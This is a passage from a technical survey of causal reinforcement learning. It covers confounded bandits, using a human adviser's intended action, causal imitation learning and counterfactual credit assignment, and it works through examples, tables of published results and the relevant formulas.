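An example of the last row is a college where one program screens applicants for admission and another for a scholarship. The college can send both programs the same CV under names that suggest different races. The experiment would be impossible if both programs worked from a single summary of the CV, because the summary would have to include both names. This restriction matters more for patients or human committees than for software, which the college could run again. In 1,000 simulations, nearly half of the screening systems trained to satisfy ordinary interventional measures of fairness still discriminated by the counterfactual measure. Systems trained on the counterfactual measure almost always passed it.

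Raghavan and Bareinboim also improve on the casino strategy. In their example, a social-media user decides each evening whether to log in by phone or computer, and wants to stay within a daily time limit. The platform exploits hidden preferences that affect both the choice of device and how long the user stays. The device also affects which advertisements appear, and these provide some information about the hidden preferences.

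| Strategy | Evenings within the limit |
|---|---|
| follow the inclination | 65% |
| ignore the inclination | 70% |
| choose the device in the light of the inclination | 75% |
| also log in briefly on a random device to see the advertisement, then choose | 80% |

They prove that no feasible strategy beats the last one in bandit problems with this structure. The proof relies on each process running only once per evening, so a user who could check the advertisements on both devices might do better.

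They add that this is more than a contextual bandit, because a version of Thompson sampling that treated the inclination and the advertisement as ordinary context had far higher regret. But a learner that could choose the login device, record the advertisement, and then choose a device for the evening would estimate the same averages as their algorithm. The causal analysis shows that these are separate choices and that there is no point in looking for a more elaborate strategy.

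Park and Lee stress that some counterfactual actions can be defined but not carried out. They start from a list of what the experimenter can do, and extend the previous section's graphical tests to the actions this list makes possible. An agent can then use the tests to discard actions that are redundant or can never be best.

### How much should a system rely on a person?

In sequential problems, the agent can treat the intended action as part of the state. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the resulting problem is an ordinary MDP, so standard planning methods apply. They also adapt the learning algorithm UCBVI to record the intended action at each step.

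The shop from earlier sections shows what this is worth. The "intention" there is the order the manager is about to place, including the stocking error: $X'=S\oplus U_1$. A program that sees both the stock level and this order can work out the hidden error, since $S\oplus X'=U_1$. Substituting this into the profit equation gives

$$Y=X\oplus X'\oplus U_3.$$

If the program always does the opposite of what the manager was about to do, it earns 0.9 a day, or 9 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. The best program that looks only at the stock earns 8.2 in total, and the manager alone earns 1. Knowing what the manager was about to do helps the program even though the manager gets every order wrong, because the mistakes are consistent.

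However, consulting the manager requires somebody to be there every day to propose an order. Bareinboim and colleagues call this a trade-off between autonomy and optimality. A fully autonomous system is more convenient, but discarding the human's input can lower its performance. Their planning algorithm looks for the best policy under a limit on how often the system may ask for that input.

In the shop, consulting the person raises a day's expected profit from 0.82 to 0.90, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.08. A system that did so on half of all days would average 0.86. If some situations are harder to interpret than others, the system should consult the person when their proposal is most likely to change the decision.

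### When does a program have an informative intention?

A program's choices, unlike a gambler's, seldom have causes that it can't see. If a program computes its intended action from recorded inputs and a random number, then anyone who has the inputs learns nothing more from the intention:

$$E[Y_x\mid o,I=x']=E[Y_x\mid o],$$

where $o$ stands for the inputs. Asking such a program to reflect on its first choice may improve its reasoning, but it can't reveal a hidden confounder.

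The intention is useful when it comes from something that saw more than the learner does. The clearest case is a human adviser, such as a doctor who examines a patient and proposes a treatment. The program has learned how each treatment turns out after each kind of proposal, and uses this to decide whether to follow the doctor's. It may learn to defer to a good doctor and to overrule one with a consistent bias. This works only if the doctor's habits remain stable, which is doubtful if doctors propose treatments differently once they know that a program may overrule them.

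An older program with different sensors can play the same role. Suppose a factory's old controller read a pressure gauge and its replacement doesn't. Engineers can keep the old controller running without letting it act, and feed its suggestions to the new one. They must leave the old controller unchanged, because retraining it would change what its suggestions mean.

The information can also get lost inside a single program, as in the forest example, where using the intended action corrected the error.

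In the factory, the designers could give the agent the missing input itself, which would be at least as informative as its intention. When there are two possible actions, the intention can separate situations into only two groups, while a pressure gauge can separate them into many. The intention is most useful when nobody can record what influenced it, as with a doctor's impression of a patient.

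## When can an agent copy an expert without seeing the rewards?

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin $U$ each round, and the reward is 1 if the play $X$ matches $U$ and 0 otherwise. An expert sees the coin and plays $X=U$, so the expert always earns 1. A program observes the expert's plays but not the coin or the rewards. It copies the expert by playing each side half the time, and earns 0.5 on average. More recordings wouldn't help, because the program already copies everything it can observe.

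Learning from examples like this is called imitation learning. It suits tasks such as driving, where a reward is hard to write down but experts are available to watch. The records in earlier sections included rewards, which let the agent estimate a policy's value. Without rewards, it can only aim to do as well as the expert. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, a program is trained to predict the expert's action from the available inputs, and the agent takes the predicted action.

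### Missing a tail light, or a horn

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, first presented in 2020, give a driving version of the coin example. Drones film a highway from above, and a program learns from the film how to follow the car in front. The film shows the cars' positions and speeds, $Z$. The human driver also reacts to the front car's tail light, $L$, which the film doesn't show. In their simplest model, $Z$ and $U$ are independent fair coins, and

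$$L\leftarrow Z\oplus U,\qquad X\leftarrow Z\oplus\neg L,\qquad Y\leftarrow X\oplus Z\oplus L,$$

where $\neg$ means "not". The driver always earns 1, because the two copies of $Z$ cancel and leave $\neg L\oplus L$. But $X$ works out as $\neg U$, so $Z$ says nothing about what the driver will do. A program that copies $P(x\mid z)$ exactly earns 0.5.

An agent can sometimes match an expert even when it lacks one of the expert's inputs. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which a driver reacts to car horns, but the program imitating the driver has no microphone. The horns depend only on where the surrounding cars are, so a program with cameras on all sides can work out what the driver heard and match the driver's perfect score. Without side cameras, no policy scores above 0.5.

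### The condition for copying

Zhang and colleagues give a test that separates such cases. Take the causal diagram and delete every arrow out of the action $X$. Any remaining connection between $X$ and the reward $Y$ comes from shared causes. Copying works if the program can see, before it acts, a set of variables $Z$ that blocks all these connections:

$$(Y\perp X\mid Z)\quad\text{in}\quad \mathcal G_{\underline X}.$$

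Here $\perp$ means "independent of", and $\mathcal G_{\underline X}$ is the diagram without the arrows out of $X$. This is called the $\pi$-backdoor condition. If some set meets it, the policy $\pi(x\mid z)=P(x\mid z)$ does exactly as well as the expert in every model that fits the diagram. If no set does, no policy computed from the recordings is guaranteed to match the expert in every such model.

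To see why the condition is enough, compare the expert's average reward with the copier's:

$$E[Y]=\sum_z P(z)\sum_x P(x\mid z)\,E[Y\mid x,z],$$
$$E[Y\mid do(\pi)]=\sum_z P(z)\sum_x \pi(x\mid z)\,E[Y\mid z,do(x)].$$

The condition makes the two expected rewards on the right equal, so the totals match when $\pi(x\mid z)=P(x\mid z)$, even if the rewards are unknown. Back-door adjustment uses the same logic, but imitation also requires the agent to observe $z$ when it acts. In the earlier example of braking on ice, weather records were enough to calculate the effect of braking, but an agent copying the driver would have to know about the ice while driving.

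Using every available input can break the condition. Suppose a driver brakes hard whenever the tail light of the car in front is on. Hard braking is right on a dry road and wrong on ice, but the driver ignores the road. The light is on half the time, and the road is icy half the time, independently of the light, so the driver is right half the time. A car in the left lane brakes if the light is on or the road is icy. The film shows the left-lane car but not the light or the ice.

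A copier that ignores the left car brakes hard at random half the time and is right half the time. If it uses the left car, it learns that the driver brakes hard two-thirds of the time when the left car brakes and never otherwise. Following that pattern makes it right only a third of the time. When the left car brakes on a dry road, the light must be on, so the driver always brakes hard. When the left car brakes on ice, the driver brakes hard only half the time. The copier can't tell these cases apart, so it brakes hard equally often in both.

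Zhang and colleagues simulated a similar situation with highway recordings. They measured the distance between the copier's distribution of rewards and the driver's, where 0 means the distributions are identical. The distance was 0.0018 for a copier that left out the other car's braking and 0.2937 for one that used it.

Even when no set of inputs passes the test, an agent can sometimes copy the expert using the recorded frequencies. Suppose the action affects the reward only through something on film, such as the gap to the car in front, and the gap accounts for every other link between action and reward. A copier that keeps a safe gap as often as the expert will earn the same rewards. If front-door adjustment gives a 70% chance of a safe gap for slow driving and 30% for fast driving, and the expert kept a safe gap 60% of the time, the copier should drive slowly with probability $(0.6-0.3)/(0.7-0.3)=0.75$.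 (The formula in the paper swaps the probabilities of the two actions.) If the expert had kept a safe gap 80% of the time, no mixture of slow and fast driving would match it.

### Several decisions in a row

Kumor and colleagues extend the test to sequences of actions, where a later action can make up for an earlier mistake. Suppose there are two types of patient, and a patient recovers if given the drug that matches their type. A doctor senses the patient's type and writes a provisional drug on the chart. A lab test then reveals the type, but the doctor just gives the drug on the chart, and cures everyone.

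A program that can't sense the type has to guess the provisional drug. If it then follows the chart, as the doctor does, it cures half of the patients. If it instead gives each patient the drug the doctor gave to patients with the same lab result, it cures everyone, even though the doctor never looked at the result.

The sequential test works backwards from the last action. For each action $X_i$, it uses a diagram $\mathcal G'_i$ in which the copier already makes all the later decisions, using its own chosen inputs. The action passes if either

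- $(X_i\perp Y\mid Z_i)$ holds in $\mathcal G'_i$ without the arrows out of $X_i$, or
- $X_i$ no longer has any directed path to $Y$ in $\mathcal G'_i$.

The provisional drug passes in the second way, because the final decision no longer depends on the chart. Kumor and colleagues prove that copying can be guaranteed to work exactly when there are input sets that let every action pass, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding those sets.

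They also generated 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams with two actions and compared ways of choosing the copier's inputs. The table gives the average gap between expert and copier in percentage points.

| Diagram | Sequential test | Everything observed | The expert's own inputs, where observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| one observed variable misleads | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| a variable matters though the expert's second action ignores it | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
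| the second action can repair the first | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| copying can't be guaranteed | no policy offered | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Gaps of 0.04 or 0.05 are sampling error. The other gaps are real but small, so the wrong inputs make little difference in a typical random model. The fall from 1 to 0.5 occurs in models that the researchers built to produce it.

### Doing better than the expert

Copying reproduces an expert's mistakes as well as their skill. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers what reward the expert might be pursuing, then looks for a policy that earns it. Bareinboim and colleagues describe this as a game:

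$$\nu^*=\min_{\pi}\max_{R}\big(E[R(Y)]-E_\pi[R(Y)]\big).$$

The learner picks the policy $\pi$ that does best compared with the expert in the worst case, where the reward function $R$ is the one that most favours the expert from a list of those considered possible. Let $\nu^*$ be the expert's performance minus the learner's in that case. If $\nu^*$ is negative, the learner beats the expert under every reward function on the list.

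Suppose a driver means to choose action 1 but takes action 0 by mistake 10% of the time, and the reward is $\alpha$ times the action. The gap between the driver's average reward and the learner's is then $\alpha(0.9-\pi(1))$, where $\pi(1)$ is how often the learner chooses action 1. If the learner knows that $\alpha$ is positive, it should always choose action 1, which earns $\alpha$, while the driver and a behavioural clone average $0.9\alpha$. If the learner doesn't know the sign of $\alpha$, the only policy guaranteed to do no worse than the driver is to copy the driver, mistakes included.

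Hidden factors can cause errors with this method too. In the coin example, every recorded play matches the coin. If the recordings showed the matches but not the coin, an agent using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would conclude that any way of playing produces a match.

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the graphical approach to this problem. In the monograph's version, the learner uses a smallest possible set of inputs that passes the sequential test. It can then calculate from the recordings how each policy would affect the outcomes that enter the reward. In a simulation, this learner beat the expert when it knew that the reward rises with two of the five outcomes. Causal cloning matched the expert, and the ordinary methods did worse. (The printed reward is the exclusive-or of the five outcomes, which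 doesn't consistently rise with any of them, so either the formula or the description must be wrong.)

All of this requires a causal diagram. *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses partial identification for cases where the diagram may not be available.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate what only the expert sees from noise that neither the expert nor the imitator sees. They use earlier parts of each recording as instrumental variables, and report better results than existing causal methods on simulated robots.

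### Mazes with wind and tremors

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) reports the largest test so far. A simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze in a hidden wind. The expert knows which way the robot faces, while the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. In a second set of mazes, a humanoid robot walks through hidden tremors, and the learner has a vibration sensor. The causal methods leave out the compass or the vibration sensor and use only the last few steps of the history.

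Tagor and colleagues applied this selection to behavioural cloning and three other algorithms. GAIL trains the learner until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. SQIL gives a reward of 1 for the expert's steps and 0 for the learner's. IQ-Learn searches for values of $Q$ that would explain the expert's choices. The table shows the percentage of successful runs after the wind or tremors changed.

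| Maze | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best of the four without causal selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| four-legged, medium | 87.6 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| four-legged, large | 55.9 | 39.8 | 7.3 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| humanoid, large | 7.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

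Some scores are higher than the expert's, but mostly by no more than chance could explain. In the four-legged mazes, the gap between the causal and ordinary methods is far too large to be chance, but it appeared only because conditions changed. While the wind stayed as it was in the demonstrations, the ordinary methods did about as well as the causal ones, and sometimes better, because the compass helped them predict the expert's actions. Testing under the original conditions would therefore not have revealed the problem.

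The algorithms were the same with and without causal selection, so the benefit came from knowing which sensor to drop. The researchers supplied that knowledge in the diagram. The theory doesn't guarantee these results, because the direction the robot faces remains hidden and the mazes therefore don't strictly meet the condition for copying.

### Braking because the brake light is on

A copier can also fail when it sees everything the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A program trained on images that include the dashboard may learn to brake in response to the light.

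Suppose that in every 100 frames of video the driver brakes for ten in a row, and the dashboard light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends, so it is 98% accurate. But a car that follows this rule will never start to brake. If the dashboard were hidden, the program would have to use the view of the road instead.

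The graphical test doesn't detect this, because it assumes that the copier learns $P(x\mid z)$ correctly for every combination of inputs. The demonstrations contain few frames in which the light is on and the road gives no reason to brake, so getting these frames wrong adds little to a program's training error.

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs in five standard control tasks and games. The programs then needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never caught up. They also cite another group's driving experiment in a realistic video game, where one program saw the car's past positions and the other didn't:

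| Inputs | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The program with history was better at predicting the demonstrated actions but drove worse.

Their remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs. The program then chooses a subset either by trying different ones and comparing total rewards, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions, so recordings of the expert aren't enough. In a hopping task, tens of trial runs were enough, while GAIL needed about 1,500. Asking the expert didn't work in the Atari games. In all the tests, the researchers had added the misleading inputs themselves.

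*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method that learns from recordings alone and addresses the common case in which a program repeats its previous action. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of the problem has so far needed either its own fix or burdensome questioning of an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Some blame feedback, in which a program's own actions lead it into situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

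### Taking one's own actions as evidence

Sequence models, such as language models, predict each item in a sequence from everything before it. They can imitate an expert by predicting the expert's next action and taking it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can fail when the expert knew something the model doesn't.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate an error they call self-delusion with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the expert chooses each box half the time and that the chosen box always contains the prize. When it acts, the model picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to having found the prize, although the true chance is 1/2.

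The model should treat its own action $a$ as an intervention. With $\theta$ for the hidden situation and $o$ for what the model observes after acting, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),$$
$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The second line drops $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that the expert would have taken that action, so the choice of action no longer counts as evidence about $\theta$, though the action's result still does.

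A model that mistakenly counts its own choices as evidence can let them outweigh the real evidence. In a second example, one of five arms pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries arm 3 and wins nothing. Its belief that arm 3 is best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If it also counts its choice as evidence, the belief rises to 33%, which makes it more likely to choose arm 3 again. Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs with this mistake, and two of them settled mainly on a wrong arm. In all three runs with the correct update, the model chose the best arm in at least eight of the last ten rounds.

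An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent avoids this error because it treats its actions as interventions. With the correct update, the copier can also learn about the hidden situation from the results of its actions, because that situation stays the same. It couldn't do this in the coin example, where every round brought a new coin.

Ortega and colleagues train a model to update correctly by letting it act and then asking for the action that the expert, who knows the hidden situation, would have taken at that point. They train the model to give the expert's action a high probability, but keep the model's own action in the history. The model therefore learns what an expert would do after actions that the expert didn't choose.

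This needs an expert who is present during training. If the model's action differs from the one in a recording, the recording doesn't show what the model's action would have led to. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a situation where the hidden factor was different. Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden factor. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues address this by training a model to infer what only the expert knew.

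A language model faces the same difficulty when it reads its own earlier sentences as if a well-informed person had written them. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu and repeats the guess after a customer corrects it. They expect the effect to be small when the rest of the conversation makes the situation clear, and large when the situation is ambiguous and the model cannot find out more.

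## Which of an agent's own actions earned the reward?

An agent that treats its own actions as interventions can learn what each one does on average, but it may still misjudge how much an action contributed to a reward. Suppose a task succeeds 95% of the time if the agent takes action A and 90% if it takes action B, and the agent chooses by coin flip, so nothing is confounded. Reward follows A almost every time, but choosing A over B raises the chance of success by only 5 percentage points, because B would usually have succeeded too.

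Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, a name that goes back to a 1961 paper by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. The problem gets harder as more actions precede a single reward.

### Comparing an action with the agent's usual behaviour

The standard measure of an action's contribution is its advantage,

$$\mathrm{Adv}_\pi(s,x)=Q_\pi(s,x)-V_\pi(s),$$

where $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected value in state $s$ when the agent picks its action from its policy $\pi$ as usual. In the example, the agent's usual success rate is 0.925, so the advantage is $+0.025$ for A and $-0.025$ for B.

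Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, interpret the advantage of an action as its causal effect, the difference between what happens when the agent takes the action and what would normally have happened. They need no special causal methods because they assume that the agent observes everything relevant.

An action's advantage is measured against what normally happens, which depends on the policy. If the agent comes to choose A 99% of the time, A's advantage shrinks to 0.0005 and B's becomes $-0.0495$, although the gap between them is still 0.05. An advantage near zero can therefore mean that an action makes no difference or that the agent almost always takes it.

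The advantage also leaves out rewards that the action doesn't affect. Suppose an agent makes 128 choices in a row, each earning a reward of 1 or 0, and no choice affects the later ones. If it chooses at random, the first choice has a $Q$ of 64.5 for the good option and 63.5 for the bad one. If it then learns to make the other 127 choices correctly, these values rise to 128 and 127, although the first choice has the same effect as before. If the first choice is still random, its advantages stay at $+0.5$ and $-0.5$.

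### Would this success have come anyway?

An advantage is an average over many occasions, so we can't tell from it whether A was necessary for one particular success, meaning that B would have failed on that occasion. Schulte and Poupart point out that answering this kind of hindsight question requires a causal model, even when the agent generated all the data itself.

A trial can narrow down the answer. Imagine 100 occasions, on 95 of which A would succeed and on 90 of which B would. B fails on ten of them. A fails on only five, so it must succeed on at least five of B's ten failures, and it may succeed on all ten. The chance that A was necessary for a given success is therefore between $5/95\approx0.053$ and $10/95\approx0.105$. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published the general bounds in 2000. With success rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ from a randomised trial, they are

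$$\max\Big(0,\frac{p_A-p_B}{p_A}\Big)\le P(\text{A was necessary}\mid\text{A succeeded})\le\min\Big(1,\frac{1-p_B}{p_A}\Big).$$

A larger trial would measure the two success rates more precisely, but it would not close the gap between the bounds. All three rows below fit the trial exactly:

| How luck carries over from A to B | Both succeed | Only A | Only B | Neither | Chance that A was necessary |
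|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| as similar as possible | 90 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.053 |
| independent | 85.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| as different as possible | 85 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.105 |

Choosing a row takes a structural causal model, which specifies what stays the same when the action changes. Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed one in 2019, the Gumbel-max model. It gives each possible outcome $i$ the score

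$$\log p_i+g_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the outcome's probability under the chosen action and $g_i$ is a random draw from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. The outcome with the highest score occurs. This reproduces the probabilities exactly. To work out what would have happened under another action, the analyst infers which draws are compatible with what did happen, keeps them, and substitutes the other action's probabilities.

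With only two outcomes, success and failure, this always gives the first row of the table, where the better action never fails if the worse one would have succeeded. That would be wrong for a drug that cures more patients overall but causes a fatal allergic reaction in a few who would have recovered on the old drug.

Such an assumption can be badly wrong. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) describes a lottery in which two people pick their favourite numbers and one of them wins. Every set of numbers has the same chance, so changing the set has an average effect of zero. Yet the winner would have lost with any other numbers. The Gumbel-max model implies instead that the winner would have won with any numbers, because the probabilities are the same for every set and the model keeps the draws fixed. Assuming independent luck gives nearly the right answer here, but it would fail if the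 prize went to a random customer regardless of the numbers.

An agent can choose well without answering this question, because average effects are enough to rank its actions. The answer matters to someone who wants to explain a particular result or assign blame for it. It can also affect how fast the agent learns, since luck makes the effects of actions harder to detect. In the example, the agent would have to try each action about 220 times before the 0.05 gap was twice its standard error.

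### Splitting a return into skill and luck

Many algorithms estimate advantages by first learning the values of states, but Pan and colleagues estimate them directly. Their program assigns a number to each action in each state, such that the numbers average to zero under the current policy. It subtracts these numbers from the rewards and adjusts them until the totals vary as little as possible. Pan and colleagues prove that the numbers that minimise this variation are the advantages. In the example, subtracting 0.025 after A and adding 0.025 after B minimises the variation.

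They compared this method with generalised advantage estimation, the usual approach, on 49 Atari games. With the same network, the direct method did better over the course of training in 32 games and worse in 10, and the other seven were too close to call. It also did better in all five games of MinAtar, a simplified version of Atari.

The 2021 method works only on data from the current policy. To learn from older experience, the program has to account for the environment's randomness as well as its own changing choices. Pan and Schölkopf do this by treating chance as a second player, which they call nature, with its own advantage:

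$$\text{return}=V_\pi(s_0)+\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(\underbrace{\mathrm{Adv}_\pi(s_t,x_t)}_{\text{skill}}+\underbrace{\gamma\big(V_\pi(s_{t+1})-E[V_\pi(s')\mid s_t,x_t]\big)}_{\text{luck}}\Big).$$

A success after A then splits into 0.925 for the usual result, 0.025 for skill and 0.05 for luck. A failure after A has the same first two terms but $-0.95$ for luck. The skill term is the same whether or not B would also have succeeded, so this split doesn't answer the hindsight question. In MinAtar, correcting for luck improved learning in games with randomness and made no difference in games without it.

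The method has since become practical for full Atari games. Pan and Schölkopf (2026) tested it on 47 games in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*. After 20 million frames, it matched Rainbow, an established algorithm, trained for 200 million. Part of that gain came from a deeper network. When Rainbow used the same type of network, the new method needed a much wider version to match it, but still used a tenth of the frames.

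They also removed one component at a time:

| Version | Score (mean of the middle half of results) |
|---|---|
| full method | 2.79 |
| recent frames instead of memory | 2.33 |
| no correction for luck | 1.75 |
| learning from 1 step at a time instead of 16 | 1.05 |

Atari games are deterministic, although the tests added some randomness by occasionally repeating the agent's previous action. Much of the "luck" therefore came from information that the agent couldn't see. Luck, like confounding, depends on what the observer knows, so an agent with better information would count less of its return as luck.

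### Judging an action with hindsight

An agent can sometimes learn afterwards how much of a reward was due to luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who joins a football game with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and they win. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as $-1$. If Alice expected an even game, an ordinary learning rule would reinforce everything she did by the full 1. Once she knows how good Megan is, she can revise her expectation. If teams with Megan win 90% of the time, the expected result was 0.8, so the rule should reinforce Alice's actions by only 0.2.

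This is valid only if the information used in hindsight doesn't depend on the action being judged. An agent can therefore adjust for Megan's ability, but not for the final score, which the action affects. If it adjusted for the score, it would always find the result exactly as expected and would never learn anything.

Mesnard and colleagues train a network to extract useful information from the rest of the episode. A second network predicts the agent's action from that information, and the first is penalised if these predictions are more accurate than those made from the policy alone. If the information is independent of the action, the learning signal has the right average and its error is no larger than before.

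Their main test has three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first, collect ten apples in the second and, if it has the key, open a door in the third for a reward of 1. In the harder version, the apples are all worth 1 in some episodes and all worth 10 in others, so they bring up to 10 or up to 100 in total. This variation makes the door's reward hard to detect. A standard actor-critic algorithm needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while the hindsight method learned to open the door much faster. Both methods solved the task when every apple was worth 1.

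In a simpler test with little random noise, the hindsight method did worse than the standard one. The hindsight information still revealed something about the action, so the agent attributed some of its own effect to chance.

The method doesn't require a full structural model, but it answers a weaker counterfactual question. Alice learns what other actions would have earned on average in games with a teammate like Megan, not what they would have earned in this game.

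In *Would I Have Gotten That Reward?* (2023), Alexander Meulemans and colleagues measure how much an action contributes to a later reward $u$:

$$w(s,x,u)=\frac{P(u\mid s,x)}{P(u\mid s)}-1=\frac{P(x\mid s,u)}{\pi(x\mid s)}-1.$$

The second form is convenient because a program can learn it by predicting earlier actions from later rewards. In the example, the agent takes A in 51.4% of successful tries and 50% of all tries, so A's contribution to a success is $0.514/0.5-1\approx0.027$. Picking up the key doesn't affect what the apples are worth, so apple rewards don't help the program predict whether the agent picked it up, and picking up the key gets no credit for them.

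An earlier method, hindsight credit assignment, guessed the action from the state the agent later reached. But the state can reveal the action even when the action made no difference to the reward. If an agent can carry either a red or a blue bag to the same prize, the bag's colour shows which one it chose, so the method treats the other choice as one that could never have led to that state. Guessing the action from the reward instead avoids this mistake. Despite the paper's title, the formula compares average chances, so it can't show whether a particular reward would have come anyway.

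### Sharing credit in a team

Suppose two robots get a reward of 1 if they both lift a table and 0 otherwise, and each independently lifts half the time. The average reward is 0.25. If both robots learn from the shared reward minus this average, a robot that lifts alone gets a signal of $-0.25$, although it did its part.

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a remedy called a counterfactual baseline. It compares the team's expected reward with the reward expected if one robot had redrawn its action from its own policy while the other kept its action. A robot that lifts alone then gets 0, since no action of its own could have earned the reward. When both lift, each gets $1-0.5=0.5$.

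Changing one robot's action at a time fails to assign credit if either robot could lift the table alone. When both lift, neither gets any credit, because the other would have managed without it. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, instead averages the difference each robot's removal makes over every order in which the robots could be removed. Removing the first robot makes no difference, and removing the second loses the whole reward. Each robot goes first in one of the two orders, so each is credited with half the reward.

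The same problem arises among one agent's actions at different times. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, treat these $T$ actions as a team. Let $f(Z)$ be the actual return minus the return when the agent redraws the actions in a set $Z$ from its policy. The credit for action $t$ is

$$\phi_t=\sum_{Z\not\ni t}\frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\big[f(Z\cup\{t\})-f(Z)\big].$$

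To compute $f(Z)$, the program replays the episode. Wherever the state and action match the original, it reuses what happened, and elsewhere it draws new luck. This is the independent row of the earlier table. Li and colleagues note correctly that any MDP can be represented this way without changing its best policy. But the assumption does affect the credit for a single episode:

| Learning signal for A | After a success | After a failure | Average |
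|---|---|---|---|
| reward minus the usual average | 0.075 | −0.925 | 0.025 |
| counterfactual, independent luck | 0.05 | −0.45 | 0.025 |
| counterfactual, Gumbel-max luck | 0.026 | 0 | 0.025 |

All three signals have the same average, so the agent would learn the same thing from any of them in the long run. The counterfactual signals are less noisy, but whether A deserves blame for a failure depends on an assumption that no trial can test.

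### Tests of counterfactual credit

In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the agent takes 100 actions, and the first leads to either a "skill" branch or a "luck" branch. The last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0 on the skill branch, while a coin toss soon after the first action decides it on the luck branch. The agent should choose the skill branch. In a version with only two actions, both chosen at random, the average reward is 0.5 on each branch, so the first action's advantage is zero. When the skill branch yields a reward of 1, the Shapley method gives 0.125 to the first action and 0.375 to the last. On the luck branch, it gives the last action nothing and the first action 0.25 if the reward is 1 or $-0.25$ if it is 0.

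Without added noise, several existing methods did as well as the new one or better. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, the new method beat them all. It used twice as many simulated steps per episode but needed at most a quarter as many episodes.

Another test is a chain of up to 25 steps, and the agent must choose correctly at every step to earn the final reward. A shortcut at each step gives about half as much reward. Every method started with a recording of one perfect run. Only the new method still worked on chains longer than ten steps, and all the others, including those of Mesnard and Meulemans, had failed by 15. The new method also needed its own way of choosing which episodes to replay. It ran 16 extra simulations per episode here, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it did not reduce the total amount of simulation.

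These are small problems with known states. The method also requires the agent to try other actions from the middle of an episode, which is possible in a simulator but not in a hospital.

The credit an action gets also depends on the policy it is compared with. In a small maze where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, Li and colleagues calculated the credit for each step of a perfect 13-step run. Nearly every step got similar credit when they compared the run with random behaviour. When they used a policy that walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, because that policy would have taken them too.

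### Single steps of language-model agents

A language-model agent may search the web, run code and consult a database before it answers, but its training often provides only one score for the whole session. *TRACER* (2026) addresses this problem for an agent that decides how much of each tool's output to keep in its context, the text it can refer back to. Keeping everything takes a lot of computation, but dropping something important causes problems later. Standard training would reinforce or discourage all these decisions equally.

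*TRACER* divides part of the penalty equally among the tools in use. To divide the rest, it trains a model to predict later costs, then computes how the prediction would change if the agent had kept one tool's output in full. Suppose the predicted cost is 0.6, and would be 0.2 with the full search results but still 0.6 with the full database output. Trimming the search results then receives a penalty of 0.4, and trimming the database output receives none. Each decision also earns credit for the text it removed.

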